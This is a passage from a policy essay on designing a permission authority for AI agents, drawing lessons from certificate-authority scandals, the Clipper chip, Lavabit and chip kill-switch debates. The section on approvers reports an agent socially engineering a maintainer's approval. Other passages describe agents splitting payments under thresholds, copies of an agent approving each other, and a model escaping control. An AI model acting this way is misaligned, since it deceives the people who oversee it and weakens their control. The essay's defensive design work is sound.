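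The override must not depend on anything that fails with the authority. Mozilla had to deliver its fix as a special add-on, which needed a signature, but engineers had switched off the signing system. Google took about an hour to post its first notice of the June 2025 outage because its status page was down too, and some customers had lost the monitoring tools they ran on Google's cloud. If staff need the authority's own login service to reach the emergency key, they won't be able to get the key when the authority is down. They should practise using the override with the authority switched off, since a rehearsal that leaves it running could miss such a dependency.

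## Preventing abuse by the authority's staff and owners

An emergency override is designed to let a few people bypass the authority's usual checks. Staff who run the tools that prepare permissions may also be able to bypass them, even though nobody planned it. If one of them issues a permission that breaks the rules, the enforcers accept it because its signature is genuine.

### Symantec's test certificates

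Symantec was one of the largest certificate authorities. On 14 September 2015, its Thawte brand signed a certificate for google.com that Google had neither requested nor authorized. Symantec's quality-assurance staff had created it while testing a product. Somogyi and Eijdenberg (2015) found the certificate in a public log and reported it in *Improved Digital Certificate Security*.

Symantec's *Test Certificates Incident Final Report* (2015) describes a review of more than 100,000 test certificates, which found 23 that staff should not have issued, for domains belonging to Google, Opera and three other organizations. Google then found several more in a few minutes, according to *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015). Symantec looked again and found another 164 for domains belonging to 76 owners, and about 2,500 for domains that nobody had registered. Symantec said that its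 testing tool had destroyed the private keys, which would have made the certificates useless to an impostor. Google asked for an outside audit to confirm this.

Symantec already had a separate team that was supposed to approve such requests. Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues* gives the company's explanation of why this safeguard failed. Some testers could use old tools that skipped the approval team. Members of the team did not always complete their checks when a request came from a colleague, and some requested certificates themselves. Most of the improper certificates, however, were issued because Symantec missed a rule change and kept using unregistered domains after April 2014, when industry rules stopped allowing it. Symantec fired three employees.

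Browsers kept trusting Symantec until a second failure, described in Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017), became public in January 2017. Symantec had let four outside companies issue certificates in its name, and one of them, CrossCert in South Korea, had improperly issued at least 127. CrossCert employees had sometimes overridden warnings in Symantec's system, and nobody at Symantec reviewed the record of overrides. By March, Google estimated that the problem affected at least 30,000 certificates.

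Symantec was too large for browsers to stop trusting its certificates all at once. They accounted for 42% of the certificate checks that Firefox made, although that figure overstates how many websites would have had trouble. According to Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI*, Chrome withdrew trust in three steps in 2018. It first rejected new certificates from Symantec's old system, then those issued before June 2016, which Chrome's developers considered the riskiest, and from October all the rest. By then Symantec had sold the business to DigiCert, another certificate authority. The withdrawal took 21 months from the first public report.

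### WoSign's false dates and hidden purchase

From 1 January 2016, certificate authorities could no longer issue website certificates that used SHA-1, an ageing hash function. Browsers enforced the ban by reading the issue date in each certificate, which the certificate authority itself writes. WoSign, a Chinese certificate authority, deliberately broke the rule by issuing certificates in January 2016 and dating them December 2015.

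Mozilla's *CA/WoSign Issues* puts the number of backdated certificates at about 67. For three of them, timestamps from public logs proved the true date. Another 62 were suspicious because they were dated 20 December 2015, a Sunday, when WoSign's staff would not normally have been issuing certificates. WoSign denied the backdating, then admitted to 64 cases when Mozilla produced its evidence, according to the PKI Consortium (2016). WoSign blamed a software fault for six.

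WoSign had also bought StartCom, an Israeli certificate authority, without telling Mozilla, whose policy required disclosure. The purchase was complete on 1 November 2015. WoSign owned all of StartCom, and WoSign's chief executive was StartCom's only director, but in September 2016 WoSign was still calling the purchase an "equity investment" and describing the two companies as independent.

Google concluded that WoSign had knowingly evaded the rules and that managers at WoSign and StartCom had tried to mislead the browser makers (Whalley, 2016, *Distrusting WoSign and StartCom Certificates*). Chrome and Firefox stopped accepting certificates that either company issued after 21 October 2016.

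This cut-off relied on the same date field that WoSign had falsified. Mozilla's *Distrusting New WoSign and StartCom Certificates* (2016) therefore threatened immediate and permanent removal if anyone found more backdating. Chrome accepted an older certificate only if it met Chrome's public-logging rules or belonged to a known customer. Mozilla's *Removing Disabled WoSign and StartCom Certificates from Firefox 58* (2017) scheduled the final removal for January 2018, the month StartCom stopped issuing certificates.

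Short-lived permissions make backdating much less useful. If the example authority tightens a rule on 1 March, an employee could try to evade it by dating a new permission 28 February. But enforcers that reject permissions more than 60 minutes old would refuse it from 1 a.m. on 1 March. If permissions lasted a year, the employee could keep issuing usable backdated ones for almost a year after the rule changed.

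### Trustico's 23,000 private keys

Trustico, a British reseller, sold certificates from the Symantec brands, which DigiCert owned by 2018. DigiCert issued the certificates and normally let resellers revoke them on their customers' behalf. On 2 February 2018, Trustico asked DigiCert to revoke every certificate its customers had ordered, about 50,000. Jeremy Rowley, a DigiCert executive, explained that month in *How do you handle mass revocation requests?* (2018) that the company did not immediately comply, partly because of the number of certificates. It insisted that the customers confirm the request unless there was evidence that their private keys had leaked.

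On 27 February 2018, Trustico's chief executive emailed DigiCert about 23,000 private keys belonging to Trustico's customers, according to DigiCert (2018). Industry rules then required DigiCert to revoke the matching certificates within 24 hours. The Register's *23,000 HTTPS certs will be axed in next 24 hours* (2018) reported that website owners had to install replacements by then or browsers would start blocking visitors, and that complaints jammed Trustico's support lines.

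Trustico had the keys because its website offered to generate them for customers, and it kept copies. It denied that any keys had been compromised and said it had lost confidence in the Symantec brands. The Register also reported an unproven suspicion that Trustico wanted to move its customers to a new supplier.

Trustico thus triggered a rule meant to protect customers and forced DigiCert into a mass revocation it had been unwilling to carry out on request. DigiCert could hardly have ignored the rule, since it now had keys that only the customers should have. The better remedy is to prevent resellers from collecting keys by having customers generate each agent's key on their own machines, preferably in hardware that will not export it. A reseller that kept the keys of 23,000 of the example authority's agents could impersonate all of them or get them all shut down.

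### Separating requests from approvals

The basic protection is that nobody can approve their own request. Symantec had such a rule, but its software did not enforce it. The signing service should compare the requester's and approver's logins and refuse to sign if both belong to the same person, and no other program should be able to reach the signing key. An auditor can test this by listing every tool that can submit a signing request, including tools that staff believe are retired, and trying to get a signature through each one without approval.

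The rule doesn't stop an approver from trusting a colleague too readily. Adding a second approver helps only if that person actually checks. If the first approver misses a share m₁ of bad requests, and the second misses a share m₂ of those the first has missed, the share that gets through is

m₁ × m₂.

If two approvers each miss 10% of improper requests independently, 1% get through. But if the second approver usually assumes that the first has checked, and so misses 80% of the requests the first missed, 8% get through, compared with 10% for a single approver. Hiding the first decision from the second approver should reduce this effect. The approvers also need separate sources of information, which Bybit's signers lacked.

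Two-person approval is practical only for rare decisions, such as registering a new customer, and it does little against the owners. Mozilla inferred that WoSign's employees issued many SHA-1 certificates by hand, because nearly all the certificates made from one template were dated on working days, apart from the suspicious Sunday batch. Requiring a second employee's approval might have changed nothing if both employees were following instructions. For decisions that the owners might want to corrupt, the second approver should work for a different organization.

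### Technical limits on what staff can sign

After the first incident, Symantec changed its tools so that staff could not request test certificates for domains the company didn't own. In a smaller incident in March 2016, a test account with approved domains produced six more improper certificates. It is safer to sign tests with a separate key that no real enforcer accepts, so that a mistake in a test doesn't affect real systems.

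The timing of a check also matters. Symantec's system checked for SHA-1 when a request arrived. Five requests arrived in 2015, before the check was switched on, and Symantec signed them in 2016, when SHA-1 certificates were forbidden. It signed a sixth in February 2016 because some customers could change the hash function while their request was waiting for approval. A check at the moment of signing would have caught all six.

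Abandoned software can bypass newer limits. In July 2016, a researcher changed one value in a request to StartCom's automatic service and received two backdated SHA-1 certificates signed by WoSign. WoSign said it had stopped using the code that produced them, but the code still worked and had access to a trusted key.

Staff sometimes have a good reason to override a limit, but CrossCert's employees are an example of what can go wrong when nobody reviews the overrides afterwards. Someone outside the team should have to approve each override, and a named person should read the full list every day. If there are too many overrides to read, the limit is probably wrong.

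Limits cannot catch a bad permission that falls within them. An employee could register a friend's fake agent and give it the standard $100 an hour, which is $876,000 a year. Catching that requires comparing the register with real customers. The people who set the limits can also change them, so the enforcers should keep their own copy of the most important limits, controlled by the companies that run the enforcers.

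### Disclosure of ownership

Mozilla's disclosure rule relied on WoSign to report honestly that it had bought StartCom. The purchase became known because outsiders investigated it. Mozilla had a Hebrew-speaking lawyer confirm the transaction with the Israeli company authorities, and technical evidence showed that StartCom was using much of WoSign's certificate-issuing system.

A hidden purchase would be especially dangerous in a threshold scheme. If WoSign and StartCom had been two of the signers in a two-of-three group, the purchase would have let WoSign sign alone, without either company's key leaving its hardware. An authority with several signers should therefore check company registers itself, perhaps every three months, and compare the signers' owners, directors and suppliers. It should also reserve the right to remove any signer that conceals a change.

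Company registers will not show every source of control over the authority. A large loan or an exclusive supply contract can give an outsider control without any transfer of shares.

### What outside audits missed

Most of these organizations had undergone outside audits.

| Organization | Audit history | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Symantec | Annual audits, with faults noted for 2015 | The 2015 reports listed the test certificates, but Google had already exposed the problem |
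| CrossCert | Audited, with the scope reduced to save money | The audit left out some of the Symantec keys under which it could issue certificates |
| WoSign | Audited by Ernst & Young's Hong Kong office | The audit missed flaws that let applicants get certificates for domains they had not shown they controlled |
| Trustico | A reseller, apparently outside the audit system | Nobody was checking whether it stored customers' keys |

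WoSign argued that the flaws were too technical for most auditors to find. Mozilla replied that a certificate authority has to tell its auditors about problems it knows of, but it also judged that the auditors "failed to detect multiple issues they should have detected" (The Register, 2016). It stopped accepting audits from the auditors' office. In the Trustico discussion, Matthew Hardeman said that, as he understood it, resellers went largely unaudited. Ryan Hurst did not see how audits under the existing rules would catch a reseller storing keys.

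Auditors who examine a random sample will usually miss rare abuses. Symantec eventually counted 187 improper certificates for other organizations' domains. If a pool of 100,000 contained that many, an auditor who picked 100 at random would have only a 17% chance of seeing even one:

1 − (1 − 187/100,000)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.17.

A 95% chance would require sampling about 1,600 certificates. Software could instead compare every certificate in the pool with a list of the domains Symantec owned. An auditor of the example authority should check all its permissions against the register, and use sampling only for questions that need human judgement, such as whether a registered customer exists.

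An audit also achieves little if nobody acts on it. Mozilla admits that it raised no objection when Symantec submitted audit reports in 2015 that criticized its practices. Symantec discovered in September 2015 that unauthorized employees could issue certificates, but did not finish removing their access until June 2016. The authority should lose some of its powers if it doesn't fix a serious problem by a set deadline. The companies that rely on the authority should choose the auditor and the audit's scope, so that the authority can't save money by leaving out the riskiest part.

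### People who approve agents' actions

Some agent actions need approval from a person, who may work for the authority or for the agent's owner. An honest approver can still let a harmful action through. If 1% of the example authority's agents each made one unusual request a day, there would be 1,000 requests to review. At two minutes each, this would require five people working eight-hour days. A single approver working eight hours would have 29 seconds per request.

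The certificate cases show some ways review can fail. Symantec's reviewers skipped checks for people they knew. A WoSign employee found an improper certificate for GitHub in a review the day after it was issued, but treated it as an oddity and did not report a fault. The fault, which let applicants add any domain to a request after the checks were over, stayed open for two more months. These employees specialized in checking requests, and an agent's owner approving purchases on a phone is unlikely to be more careful. The cases don't give an error rate or separate the effects of fatigue, misplaced trust and poor training.

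An authority can measure how often its approvers wrongly approve requests by mixing in test requests that they should refuse. If they approve 14 out of 200, their measured error rate is 7%, and the true rate is probably between about 4% and 11%. Comparing the rate early and late in a shift, or on quiet and busy days, would show how much fatigue contributes. The system must block the test requests before they reach the real signing key, or the authority will sign the ones that are approved, as Symantec did with its test certificates.

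An agent may also try to persuade its approvers. According to Bhushan, the UK AI Security Institute found in 2026 that an agent being tested had used social engineering to seek approval from the maintainer of an open-source project, who decides which changes to accept. Software the agent cannot influence should therefore describe the action to the approver, who should treat the agent's own explanation as a claim to check. Apart from this explanation, the agent should have no way to contact the approver.

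An agent should not be able to choose its approver. If each approver independently has a 5% chance of wrongly accepting a given harmful request, an agent that can try 20 approvers has a 64% chance of success. A refusal should apply to every later request for the same action, even if the agent rewords the request or sends it through a copy of itself.

### Caps on requests and approval by copies

A cap on requests per approver keeps the work manageable. At 200 requests a day, each approver would spend under seven hours on decisions. Requests above the cap should wait or fail, because approving them automatically would reward an agent for flooding the queue. But an agent that floods the queue could still block other agents' urgent requests, so each agent also needs its own limit. Blycha and colleagues propose that an agent and its copies share one limit.

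A spending threshold gives agents and their owners a reason to avoid asking for approval. If purchases above $50 need approval, an agent can pay for a $60 item in two payments of $30. The threshold should therefore apply to the total an agent spends with one seller over a day or a week.

Blycha and colleagues propose that government departments send any decision the law reserves for a particular official to that official before the agent acts, and record who decided and which version of the rules applied. When several agencies share a service, each agency would have to approve any payment above a set amount. This is another form of two-person approval, and it will fail in the same way if each agency assumes the others have checked the payment.

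Using agents as approvers would reduce the load on people, but an agent could use a copy of itself to approve its own requests. Blycha and colleagues prevent the most direct form of this by banning an agent from answering questions from its own copies, but two copies of the same parent could still approve each other's requests. Zhu and Wang's ledger records every agent's ancestors, so an enforcer could use it to reject any approval from an agent that shares an ancestor with the requester.

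Even unrelated agents may run on the same language model, so a document that manipulates one could also manipulate the other. An approving agent should at least use a different model and should not read the documents that prompted the request. A person should still decide on irreversible actions, and the cap on requests should be low enough to give that person time to check them.

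## Limiting political and commercial control of the authority

A government or a powerful company may be able to use a court order or a rule change to lawfully obtain a permission that an employee could issue only by breaking the authority's rules. Requiring two people to approve a permission gives little protection when both are following orders.

### Orders to sign, orders to refuse and slanted rules

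Capture can take three forms.

| Form of capture | Who could bring it about | How it would show |
|---|---|---|
| An order to sign something the authority would otherwise refuse | a court, police force or intelligence agency, or the authority's owner | a signed permission or software update that no customer asked for |
| An order to refuse something the rules allow | the same bodies, a sanctions office, or a supplier the authority can't do without | lawful agents that lose their permissions together, or applications that never get an answer |
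| Rules written to suit established companies | legislators, regulators and standards committees that those companies lobby | newcomers that wait longer, pay more or fail more often with similar applications |

The owner giving the orders may be hard to identify, as when WoSign secretly bought StartCom.

Slanted rules are the hardest to recognize because they can look neutral. Suppose the example authority requires every customer to pay $500,000 a year for a security audit. The audit would cost $5 per agent for a company with 100,000 agents and $5,000 per agent for a company with 100. This difference doesn't prove capture, since the audit may still be worth having.

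Refusal rates are better evidence of favoritism. Suppose the authority refuses 2% of applications from established companies but 8 out of 100 from newcomers. If newcomers faced the same 2% rate, eight or more refusals would occur by chance only about once in 1,000 times. The difference might arise because newcomers have weaker security, so an auditor should also arrange for a well-known company and an unknown one to submit identical applications.

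Chip makers could also use licensing for their own commercial ends. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that hardware controls could help chip makers enforce their terms of service. Some customers have breached Nvidia's terms by connecting large numbers of its gaming chips to train AI, because this can be cheaper than buying chips made for data centres. A control that prevented this would protect Nvidia's prices even if it did not improve safety.

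### The Clipper chip and stored master keys

In April 1993 the US government announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but leave investigators a way to listen. Each chip had its own key, and the government would keep a copy in two halves, one at NIST and one at a Treasury Department office. An investigator with legal authorization could collect both. The split protected the key from a single dishonest official, but both offices belonged to the executive branch, so one administration controlled both halves.

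Before decrypting a call, the receiving chip checked for a data field that would let investigators recover the call's key. In *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994), Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories showed that this check relied on only 16 bits. With about 65,000 tries, which took less than an hour, a caller could find a false field that passed the check and prevented investigators from decrypting the call. Few people bought the chip, and the government had given up on it by 1996.

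Officials renewed their demands for access to encrypted data when smartphones began encrypting by default. *Keys Under Doormats* (2015), a reply by Abelson, Anderson and 13 other computer scientists, argued that storing master keys would undo the practice of deleting keys after use, which protects old messages from later theft. It also argued that the extra machinery would create new flaws and that the stored keys would attract attackers. The paper asked which governments would get access, since a company that unlocks messages for the United States can expect the same demand from China.

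An authority's signing key can't decrypt old messages, so that part of the argument doesn't apply here, but the rest does. Once a government knows that an authority can stop any agent in the world, it has a reason to demand that power for itself, and so do its rivals.

### Lavabit's surrendered key

Lavabit was an encrypted email service in Texas with about 400,000 users. In June 2013 the FBI obtained an order to record who one user was communicating with. The user was later identified as Edward Snowden, who had leaked documents from the National Security Agency. Lavabit's owner, Ladar Levison, offered to collect the data on that account himself. Prosecutors declined and obtained a warrant for the private key that protected every user's connection to the site.

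Levison handed over the key as 11 pages of tiny print, which prosecutors called illegible. The judge fined him $5,000 a day until he supplied a usable copy. He supplied one after two days and closed Lavabit the next day, 8 August. A secrecy order prevented him from telling users why. When the court papers became public in October, the certificate authority GoDaddy revoked Lavabit's certificate because someone else had the key. An appeals court upheld the penalty in 2014, mainly because Levison had not raised his legal objections in time.

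An investigation of one person exposed the key that protected every customer. A separate key for each customer would reduce that danger. Keeping the key in a hardware module that cannot export it would also help, but a court could still order the authority to use the module. Closing in protest is a poor option for an authority because every agent that depends on it would stop.

### Apple's refusal to sign

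In February 2016 a US magistrate judge ordered Apple to help the FBI open an iPhone used by one of the attackers who killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The phone could erase its data after ten wrong passcodes. The FBI wanted Apple to write a version of the phone's software without this protection and sign it, because an iPhone accepts only software with Apple's signature.

The order's terms were narrow, allowing Apple to tie the software to that one phone and keep it on its own premises. Apple replied that other prosecutors would want the same thing, and Manhattan's district attorney already had about 175 locked Apple devices. Apple also estimated that the work would take six to ten people two to four weeks. In March the FBI got into the phone with outside help and dropped the case, so no higher court decided whether the order was lawful.

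The order to Apple rested on the All Writs Act of 1789, a general law that lets courts issue orders they need to carry out their other powers. An authority for agents would find it harder than Apple did to object that complying is a burden. The example authority already signs 200,000 permissions an hour, so signing one more would take almost no extra work.

### Kazakhstan's national root certificate

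A government can also create an authority and make people trust it. In July 2019, internet providers in Kazakhstan told customers to install a government-controlled root certificate, which would let the government impersonate websites and read encrypted traffic. Sundara Raman, Evdokimov and colleagues found in *Investigating Large Scale HTTPS Interception in Kazakhstan* (2020) that the system targeted 37 domains, mostly social media and communication services, and was active on and off for 21 days.

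Kazakhstan's government stopped in August and described the episode as a test. Google, Mozilla and Apple then blocked the certificate in their browsers, even for people who had installed it. Browser makers did the same when the government tried again in December 2020. They could resist because they wrote the enforcers' software and were outside the country. A government that also controlled the enforcers would not face this obstacle.

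Refusals can also drive people to a new authority. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, sanctions left many Russian websites unable to renew certificates from Western authorities. Russia set up its own certificate authority, which Yandex's browser accepted but Chrome and Firefox did not.

### Nvidia's case against kill switches

The argument over chip licences repeats much of the one over Clipper. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* reports that in summer 2025 China's internet regulator accused Nvidia of putting a remote kill switch in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, and demanded documents. Meanwhile, some people in the United States wanted chips to have such controls. Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, responded to both in August in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, writing that Nvidia's chips do not have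 kill switches and should not.

Reber listed machines that use Nvidia's chips, including MRI scanners and air-traffic radar, where a wrongful shutdown could endanger lives. He also cited Clipper as a warning. PC Perspective's *NVIDIA Says No To Backdoors In Their Hardware* (2025) summarizes his answer to the comparison with the remote-wipe feature on phones, which is that owners can turn that feature off and the manufacturer can repair flaws in it, but neither is possible with a control built into the hardware.

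HotHardware's *NVIDIA Slams Backdoor In Scathing Dismissal Of AI Chip Kill Switches* compares this stance to Apple's in 2016. But Apple was fighting a court order, while Nvidia was trying to reassure customers, including Chinese ones who might have stopped buying. Nvidia's commercial interest doesn't make Reber's argument wrong.

The argument is strongest against a secret, remote-controlled switch. Petrie's offline licence differs because buyers would know about it and the chip would not need to connect to the regulator. Its firmware version could also be fixed with an update, but a government could order the manufacturer to sign a harmful update, much as the FBI tried to do with Apple. A designer therefore has to choose between a control whose flaws can't be fixed and one that anyone with power over the manufacturer can change.

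### The case for a reliable stop

Supporters of chip controls reply that some AI systems may be too dangerous to build at all. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a "Compute Pause Button" to prevent training runs above a set computing threshold. Chips would need licences or have built-in limits, and large clusters might shut down automatically when they exceeded it. Al Ramiah and colleagues argue that rules on the use of finished models come too late, because a model might escape human control before anyone applied them. They want dangerous training to be technically infeasible as well as illegal.

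Making the control optional, like a phone's remote wipe, would not settle the dispute, because a developer determined to train a dangerous model would turn it off. O'Gara and colleagues add that reliable controls could reassure rival companies and governments that nobody was cheating, giving each less reason to race. They also think governments are more likely than companies to put safety first, because companies face commercial pressure to release products quickly. But they warn that regulators with too much power over chips could hinder legitimate business and restrict personal freedom.

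The threshold is open to capture. Al Ramiah and colleagues want regulators to be able to revise it quickly because better methods keep reducing the computing power needed for a capable model. Whoever influences those revisions could set the threshold just above what an established company needs and just below what its next competitor needs.

Tegmark and Omohundro, who favour strict hardware controls, also warn that giving a small group great power makes its members targets. An advanced AI system might persuade, bribe or blackmail them. Tegmark and Omohundro also worry about companies capturing their regulators, and they think that no technical safety work would suffice if the first company to build superintelligence could capture its national government. They propose fixing in advance the conditions under which hardware may act, with a formal procedure, such as a vote, for changing them.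 Officials would then have less to decide from day to day, but an attacker could still target the voters.

Neither side can show how likely its feared outcome is. Nvidia's objections are good reasons to exclude medical and transport equipment and to keep any control open to inspection. They don't remove the concern about a model that nobody can stop, but that concern doesn't justify giving one official control of a shutdown switch.

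### The Chip Security Act and the bills on AI models

The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, is more modest than a licensing scheme because its measures would locate chips but not stop them. Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that Commerce Department rules would require companies exporting advanced AI chips to track the chips' locations or monitor inventories. Exporters could comply through inspections, company statements or signals from the chip itself, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

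The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip makers including Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the Act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment.

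The Act was not yet law on 4 December 2026. The day before, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, had backed adding it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. Politico called this a significant endorsement (quoted in Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*), and Faisal reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose agreement the plan needed. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety advocacy group, gave at least a couple of the chip measures up to a 65% chance of passing (Marketplace, 2026, *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*). China had already objected to the plan in July (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

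Location tracking could become part of a kill switch for chips. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that location checks could help a government deactivate chips found in countries under export controls. They also say that a regulator could assume a violation when a chip's location is uncertain. If that assumption led to a shutdown, a slow network connection could stop an honest customer's work.

Companies are acquiring similar powers without legislation. Faisal reports that Nvidia said on 30 November that it would require foreign companies that rent out its chips to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the chips for US government audits.

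Other bills would regulate AI models directly. Transformer, a news site about AI policy, described three major proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but none is law. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. Because the regulator would approve each model only once, an outage there would delay new releases but would not stop agents already in use. By contrast, Blycha and colleagues point out that a section of President Trump's June 2026 executive order on AI expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing of new models.

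If Congress passed both the Chip Security Act and one of these bills, the same department would track chips and rule on models. Anyone who captured its leadership would gain influence over both.

### Who should run a registry of agents

Blycha and colleagues want the registry that identifies agents to be independent of every company that operates or deploys them. A government could run it or accredit an independent operator, which would owe duties of independence, accuracy and confidentiality to a court or regulator. They compare it to a land registry, whose rules mostly come from legislation and don't change to suit one company's business.

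A sovereign registry, one under a nation's own control, guards against commercial capture better than against political capture. It protects the nation from foreign companies and governments, but the nation's own government could still order it to remove a critic's agents. A registrar who served a fixed term and whom only a court could remove could resist such an order more easily. Storing little information also helps. Blycha and colleagues would keep people's names out of the public record and leave details of agents' actions with the parties concerned.

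The plan from Blycha and colleagues still depends on a company. A country could switch to other registry software that follows the same open protocols, but it would rely on the protocols' steward, currently their developer Nooriam, to specify them and certify products. Blycha and colleagues suggest that an independent standards body could take over, and a government should probably insist on this before making registration compulsory.

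### Narrow powers and published reasons

The law that creates an authority should list the grounds on which it may refuse or revoke a permission, and bar courts from using general laws such as the All Writs Act to add others. A legislature can later change that law, so the enforcers also need their own limits. If they reject any permission above $100 or longer than 60 minutes, a court cannot bypass those limits through the authority alone. It would have to order the companies that run the enforcers to change the limits, and each company could object.

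The authority should give every refused applicant a signed statement of the legal ground for the refusal and the facts behind it. Without this statement, a refusal may leave no evidence. An application that gets no answer within a day should count as refused, so that the applicant can appeal.

Secret orders are harder to deal with. A short delay in publication may be reasonable during an investigation, but the secrecy should expire unless a judge renews it. The authority should also publish how many orders it receives, who sent them and how many agents they affected, information of a kind that Levison could not publish in 2013.

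### Appeals with deadlines

A refusal by the example authority stops an agent within an hour, but an appeal might take ten days. If the agent could do nothing during the appeal, its owner would lose 240 hours of work to a mistaken refusal. If the agent could keep working with its spending capped at a reduced $10 an hour, a rogue agent could spend at most $2,400 before the decision, compared with $24,000 at the usual cap. An agent that might copy itself or leak files should stop completely, because a spending cap would not contain the harm.

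An emergency stop should take effect immediately but lapse after perhaps 72 hours unless an independent panel confirms it, so the official who ordered it has to justify it promptly.

The appeals process needs a rule for when the panel misses a deadline. If late appeals were approved automatically, a company could overwhelm the panel by filing too many, but if they were refused automatically, the authority could win by delaying. It is safer to send a late case to a court and keep the temporary restrictions until the court rules. Customers also need a way to appeal together, since no panel could hear 100,000 cases separately after a mass refusal.

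### Signers in several countries

If an authority needs signatures from three of its five signers and each signer is in a different country, no single government can make the authority sign or refuse by giving orders only within its own borders. But governments often cooperate, and a signer with an American parent company may have to obey an American court wherever its office is. The authority should therefore count each signer under every country that can give it orders.

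Political disputes would make the scheme less reliable. If two governments withdrew their signers, the remaining three would all have to sign every permission. If each were out of service 1% of the time, the authority would be unable to sign for about 11 days a year, compared with five minutes with all five signers taking part.

Requiring foreign parties to sign the licences for licensed chips would offer little protection from the manufacturer's government, which could order the manufacturer to sign firmware that ignored all licence signatures. O'Gara and colleagues list licences issued by several parties as an open research question, and any answer would also have to cover the key used to sign firmware.

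### A way to change authority

Customers have more power over an authority if they can leave it. Letting enforcers accept permissions from any of several authorities would make leaving easy, but a thief could then target the least secure one. A standby authority avoids this problem. Enforcers have its public key installed in advance but don't use it until a set procedure activates it and retires the old key. The standby needs a current copy of the register and should practise taking over.

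The procedure must be hard to abuse, or a government could use it to impose an authority of its own, as Kazakhstan tried to do. One option is to require both a court ruling and a two-thirds vote of the companies that run the enforcers. Each company should have one vote, because large companies might dominate if votes were weighted by number of agents. Companies under common ownership should count as one.

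Customers need to be able to switch quickly from a captured authority to another one. Chrome took 21 months to withdraw trust from Symantec's certificates, and a captured authority could do a lot of harm in that time. With short-lived permissions and a standby key already in place, the example authority's customers could switch within hours. Owners of licensed chips without a standby key would have to wait for the manufacturer to sign new firmware, so the manufacturer could keep them tied to the old authority by refusing.

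## Detecting false permissions and withdrawing trust

A standby authority helps little until someone notices that the current one has issued permissions it shouldn't have. The break-in at DigiNotar exposed the same problem with certificate authorities and led to Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that list newly issued website certificates. An authority for agents could publish its permissions in similar logs.

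### How a transparency log works

A log is useful only if its operator can't alter or remove an entry without being detected. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) specifies a log that prevents this with a Merkle tree, which reduces any number of entries to a single hash.

Suppose the log contains four permissions, A, B, C and D. The log hashes each one, giving a = H(0 ‖ A) and likewise b, c and d. It then hashes the results in pairs:

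ab = H(1 ‖ a ‖ b), cd = H(1 ‖ c ‖ d), root = H(1 ‖ ab ‖ cd).

The 0 and 1 prevent anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as an entry. Changing one character of any permission would change the root, which the log signs together with the number of entries.

In a proof of inclusion for C, the log supplies only d and ab. An enforcer that has C can compute c, then cd, then the root, and compare that root with the signed one to confirm that C is in the log.

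A proof of consistency shows that the log has only grown. If permissions E and F arrive, the new root is

H(1 ‖ old root ‖ ef).

Someone who kept the old root needs only ef to check that the new root contains it. If the operator had altered A in the meantime, the check would fail.

The proofs stay small as the log grows. The example authority signs about 1.75 billion renewals a year, and proving that one of them is in the log would take at most 31 hashes, or about a kilobyte. *Right to History* (2026) applies the same kind of log to the actions an agent takes on a computer.

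### What enforcers must refuse

According to Laurie and colleagues, the logs "do not themselves prevent misissuance". A thief with the example authority's key could log a forged permission and spend the money before anyone read the entry. The log makes it possible to discover the theft if enforcers refuse every permission that isn't in it. Otherwise the thief would not log the forgeries.

On the web, a log that accepts a certificate returns a signed timestamp, which commits the log's operator to adding the certificate within a set time. Many browsers refuse a certificate without timestamps from at least two logs. But a timestamp doesn't prove that the certificate is already in the log. The operator may have up to 24 hours to add it, and by then any of the example authority's permissions would have expired.

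The example authority's enforcers should therefore require a proof of inclusion. The authority could send its new permissions to the log once a second, about 56 at a time, and pass the proofs on to the agents. An enforcer would refuse any permission whose proof didn't lead to a root signed by a log it recognized. The extra second wouldn't affect agents that renew half an hour early. With only one log, an outage would stop new permissions from working, so the authority should use three logs and have enforcers accept proofs from any two.

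A dishonest log operator could also show an enforcer a tree that contains a forgery and show everyone else a tree without it. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that their auditing methods don't prevent this, so users have to trust each log's operator. Enforcers can reduce the risk by exchanging signed roots with outside observers. Two different roots for the same number of entries would prove that the operator had cheated. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) similarly requires a company that claims complete, tamper-proof logs to check them against a checkpoint held by another party. The company must also check for missing entries by comparing the logs with a record that the agent doesn't write.

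### Twelve certificates in plain view

A program called a monitor also has to read the log. It fetches every new entry, looks for suspicious ones and checks that the entries produce the signed root.

From February 2024 to August 2025, Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued 12 certificates for the internet address 1.1.1.1 without permission. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, runs a public service for looking up domain names at that address. All 12 were in public logs. Cloudflare runs its own log and sells a service that alerts customers to certificates like these, but it learned about the 12 from outsiders in September 2025.

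Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) gives three reasons why the company did not detect the certificates itself. Its alerts did not cover certificates for IP addresses. It had too many certificates to review by hand, and its filters weren't good enough to pick out the suspicious ones. Because the alerts were so noisy, it had not switched them on for all its domains. Staff then misjudged two outside reports before a third reached the right team. One certificate had gone unrevoked for more than three months.

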